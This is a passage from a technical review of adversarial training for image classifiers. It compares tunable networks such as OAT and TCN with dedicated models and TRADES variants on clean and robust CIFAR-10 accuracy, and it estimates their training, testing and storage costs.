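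The mixed-loss models look implausibly good beside these alternatives. With λ = 0.1, the dedicated model in OAT's comparison had 91.81% clean accuracy and 47.10% robust accuracy under PGD-7. TRADES with β = 0.1 had 91.31% and 26.53%, and Hou and Liu's model trained at 2/255 had 91.11% and 28.68%, both under PGD-20. The networks and attacks differ, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, going from PGD-7 to PGD-20 lowered robust accuracy by only about four points. A similar drop here would still leave a gap of about 15 points.

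Gradient masking could explain much of the measured robustness, since a similar network in the dual batch normalization experiments lost most of its robustness under AutoAttack. If so, OAT's close match to the mixed-loss curve may only mean that both have gradient masking. Testing both with AutoAttack, alongside models trained at several budgets, would settle this.

Changing the training budget can be enough to match a more elaborate objective. Gowal and colleagues raised the budget of plain adversarial training to 9.6/255 and got 83.60% clean and 51.81% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 82.74% and 51.91% for TRADES. With 500,000 additional images, plain training had 1.0 point more clean accuracy and 0.7 points less robust accuracy than TRADES. They only tried slightly larger budgets, so their results do not show whether smaller budgets give the best possible models for users who want more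 clean accuracy.

TCN's baselines are dedicated models for different budgets, but they are weak, so the next table adds better-tuned ones. All are ResNet-18 networks tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TCN set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 25.28% |
| Hou and Liu's dedicated model, trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% |
| Pang and colleagues' adversarial training | 82.46% | 48.39% |
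| Pang and colleagues' modified TRADES | 83.75% | 49.57% |

TCN's clean accuracy is 3.7 points higher than the modified TRADES model's, but its robust accuracy is 24.3 points lower. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, TCN has 24.47% robust accuracy, less than half the 50.80% that Gowal and colleagues got from plain adversarial training. Hou and Liu did not try a better training recipe, which might help TCN as much as it helps dedicated models.

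### How much of the trade-off comes from the definition

Pang and colleagues argue that part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from how researchers define robust error. The usual definition compares the network's prediction on an altered image x′ with the true class probabilities of the original image x:

average over x of max KL( p(y|x) ‖ f(y|x′) )

Here p gives the true probabilities, f gives the network's, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The maximum is over all x′ within the budget.

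Suppose the true probability that an ambiguous image is a cat is 90%, and the probability for another image within the budget is 70%. Under the usual definition, the network should predict 90% for both when the first is the original, and 70% for both when the second is. A network that gives the true probability for each image therefore still has a positive error, and minimizing this error makes the network less accurate and too smooth. Pang and colleagues replace p(y|x) with p(y|x′), so the network only has to match the true probability for the image it receives. A network that always does so has zero error, which in principle removes the conflict.

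The new error is hard to minimize directly, because nobody knows how the true probabilities change from one image to the next. If a proper distance D replaces KL, however, the two errors bound each other:

|usual error − C| ≤ new error ≤ usual error + C

C is the average, over all images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error helps at first, but once it falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit on the new error. In a small artificial example where C was about 0.12, the new error began to rise when the usual error fell to roughly that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why robust accuracy falls late in training.

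Replacing KL divergence with squared error in TRADES, and also limiting the loss, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.47% to 83.75% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%. Ordinary training of the same architecture gives about 95% clean accuracy, so the changes recover roughly a sixth of the clean accuracy that TRADES loses. Some of the gain may come from a different learning rate.

The new definition does not change the accuracies that users see. Pang and colleagues assume that changes within the budget never alter an image's most likely true class, and they keep the usual tests. They also say that a trade-off remains in practice because training data are limited.

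Their assumption fails in the artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues, where an attacked input looks exactly like a clean input from the other class. The new definition would therefore count the other class as the right answer. That removes the conflict by definition, but it doesn't help someone whose input an attacker has changed.

Better training can make the control less useful, at least over part of its range. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES models at five values of β, using a million artificial training images and squared error. Lowering β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28% and lowered robust accuracy only from 60.78% to 60.13%, so most users would choose β = 2.

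### Dedicated methods of 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods also start from the idea that adversarial training makes networks too smooth. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) measured how much an attack changes the logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The logits changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the network already responds too little to the images on which the attack succeeded, and that its decision boundary is in the wrong place. Their method, RPAT, rewards logits that change steadily as an image moves from its clean to its attacked version.

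*Robust Alignment* has a similar aim but treats images near the decision boundary differently. In its experiments, these are images that the model classifies correctly but that an attack of at most 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Training with much smaller changes to these images hardly affected robustness and could raise clean accuracy, so the paper's method, RAAT, uses a smaller fixed limit on changes to them.

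Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that memorizing hard training images lowers robust accuracy on test images. When they cut the learning rate late in adversarial training, the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images, and its robust test accuracy began to fall. Their method, DPLS, trains the network to be less certain about images that are harder to learn.

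*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* presents SAFT, which reduces the memory needed for training by starting from a pretrained network and changing only the 5% or so of weights with the largest gradients under attack. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, SAFT was 3.50 points more robust than low-rank adapters on one vision transformer and 3.35 points on another. On a third, ViT-B, it was also more robust than adversarial training of all the weights, although it changed only 3.6% of them.

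None of the papers on OAT, FLOAT, SMART, SOLAR or TCN compares its method with any of these four. Most of those papers predate the four methods, but TCN is also from 2026, and the strongest single-network methods it is compared with date from 2019 to 2021. Wang and Liu, in turn, compare RPAT with 12 recent methods but include no tunable network in their survey of work on the trade-off. The two approaches could probably be combined, since Wang and colleagues point out that OAT can use other losses, such as the TRADES loss.

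### When one tunable network saves computation

A tunable network can save computation once a user needs three operating points. This estimate counts one forward and backward pass on one image as a unit. OAT trains on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 200 epochs. Each image takes seven units for the attack and two for the update in every epoch, for a total of 90 million units. A dedicated model with λ between 0 and 1 also takes 90 million. A model trained only on attacked images takes 80 million, and an ordinary one takes 10 million.

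The table is for a user who wants both extremes, with points added between them. The figures in the third column hold only if ten passes of fine-tuning are enough for each added point, as they were when Croce and colleagues adapted robust networks to new attacks.

| Operating points | Dedicated models from scratch | Extremes from scratch, others fine-tuned | OAT | FLOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 million | 90 million | 90 million | 45 million |
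| 3 | 180 million | 95 million | 90 million | 45 million |
| 5 | 360 million | 104 million | 90 million | 45 million |
| 10 | 810 million | 126 million | 90 million | 45 million |

With only two points, OAT saves no computation. With five, it takes a quarter of the computation of separate training but only 13% less than fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that short fine-tuning matches full training at intermediate values of λ, so the estimates in the third column may be optimistic. FLOAT's advantage over a single dedicated model is also less than twofold in practice. Kundu and colleagues measured an advantage of at most 1.37-fold.

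Tuning increases the number of operating points a developer must need before a tunable model saves computation. If a developer trains OAT with three sets of λ values to find a good one, it takes less computation than separately trained models only when at least five operating points are needed. TCN's developers trained it with four weights on clean images. Four such runs take about as much computation as the four adversarially trained models they would replace, or around a third less if the code skips the attack whenever the budget is 0.

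A tunable network does not reduce the computation needed for careful testing. The attacks that Gowal and colleagues used take up to 3,000 steps per image, or 30 million units for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Skipping images that the network already misclassified under an earlier attack might halve this. Testing five settings would then take about 75 million units, nearly as much as training OAT. Training and testing together would take 165 million units for five settings with OAT, 179 million with fine-tuning and 435 million with separate training.

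OAT takes less storage than two dedicated models, so it saves space whenever a device needs two or more operating points. SAFT could weaken this advantage. It changes 3.1 million weights on ViT-B, so a device could store one pretrained network and a small set of changes for each operating point. Ten sets would add about 36% to the network's size, plus the positions of the changed weights, while OAT's FiLM layers add 47% to a ResNet34. Each set would still need its own training run.
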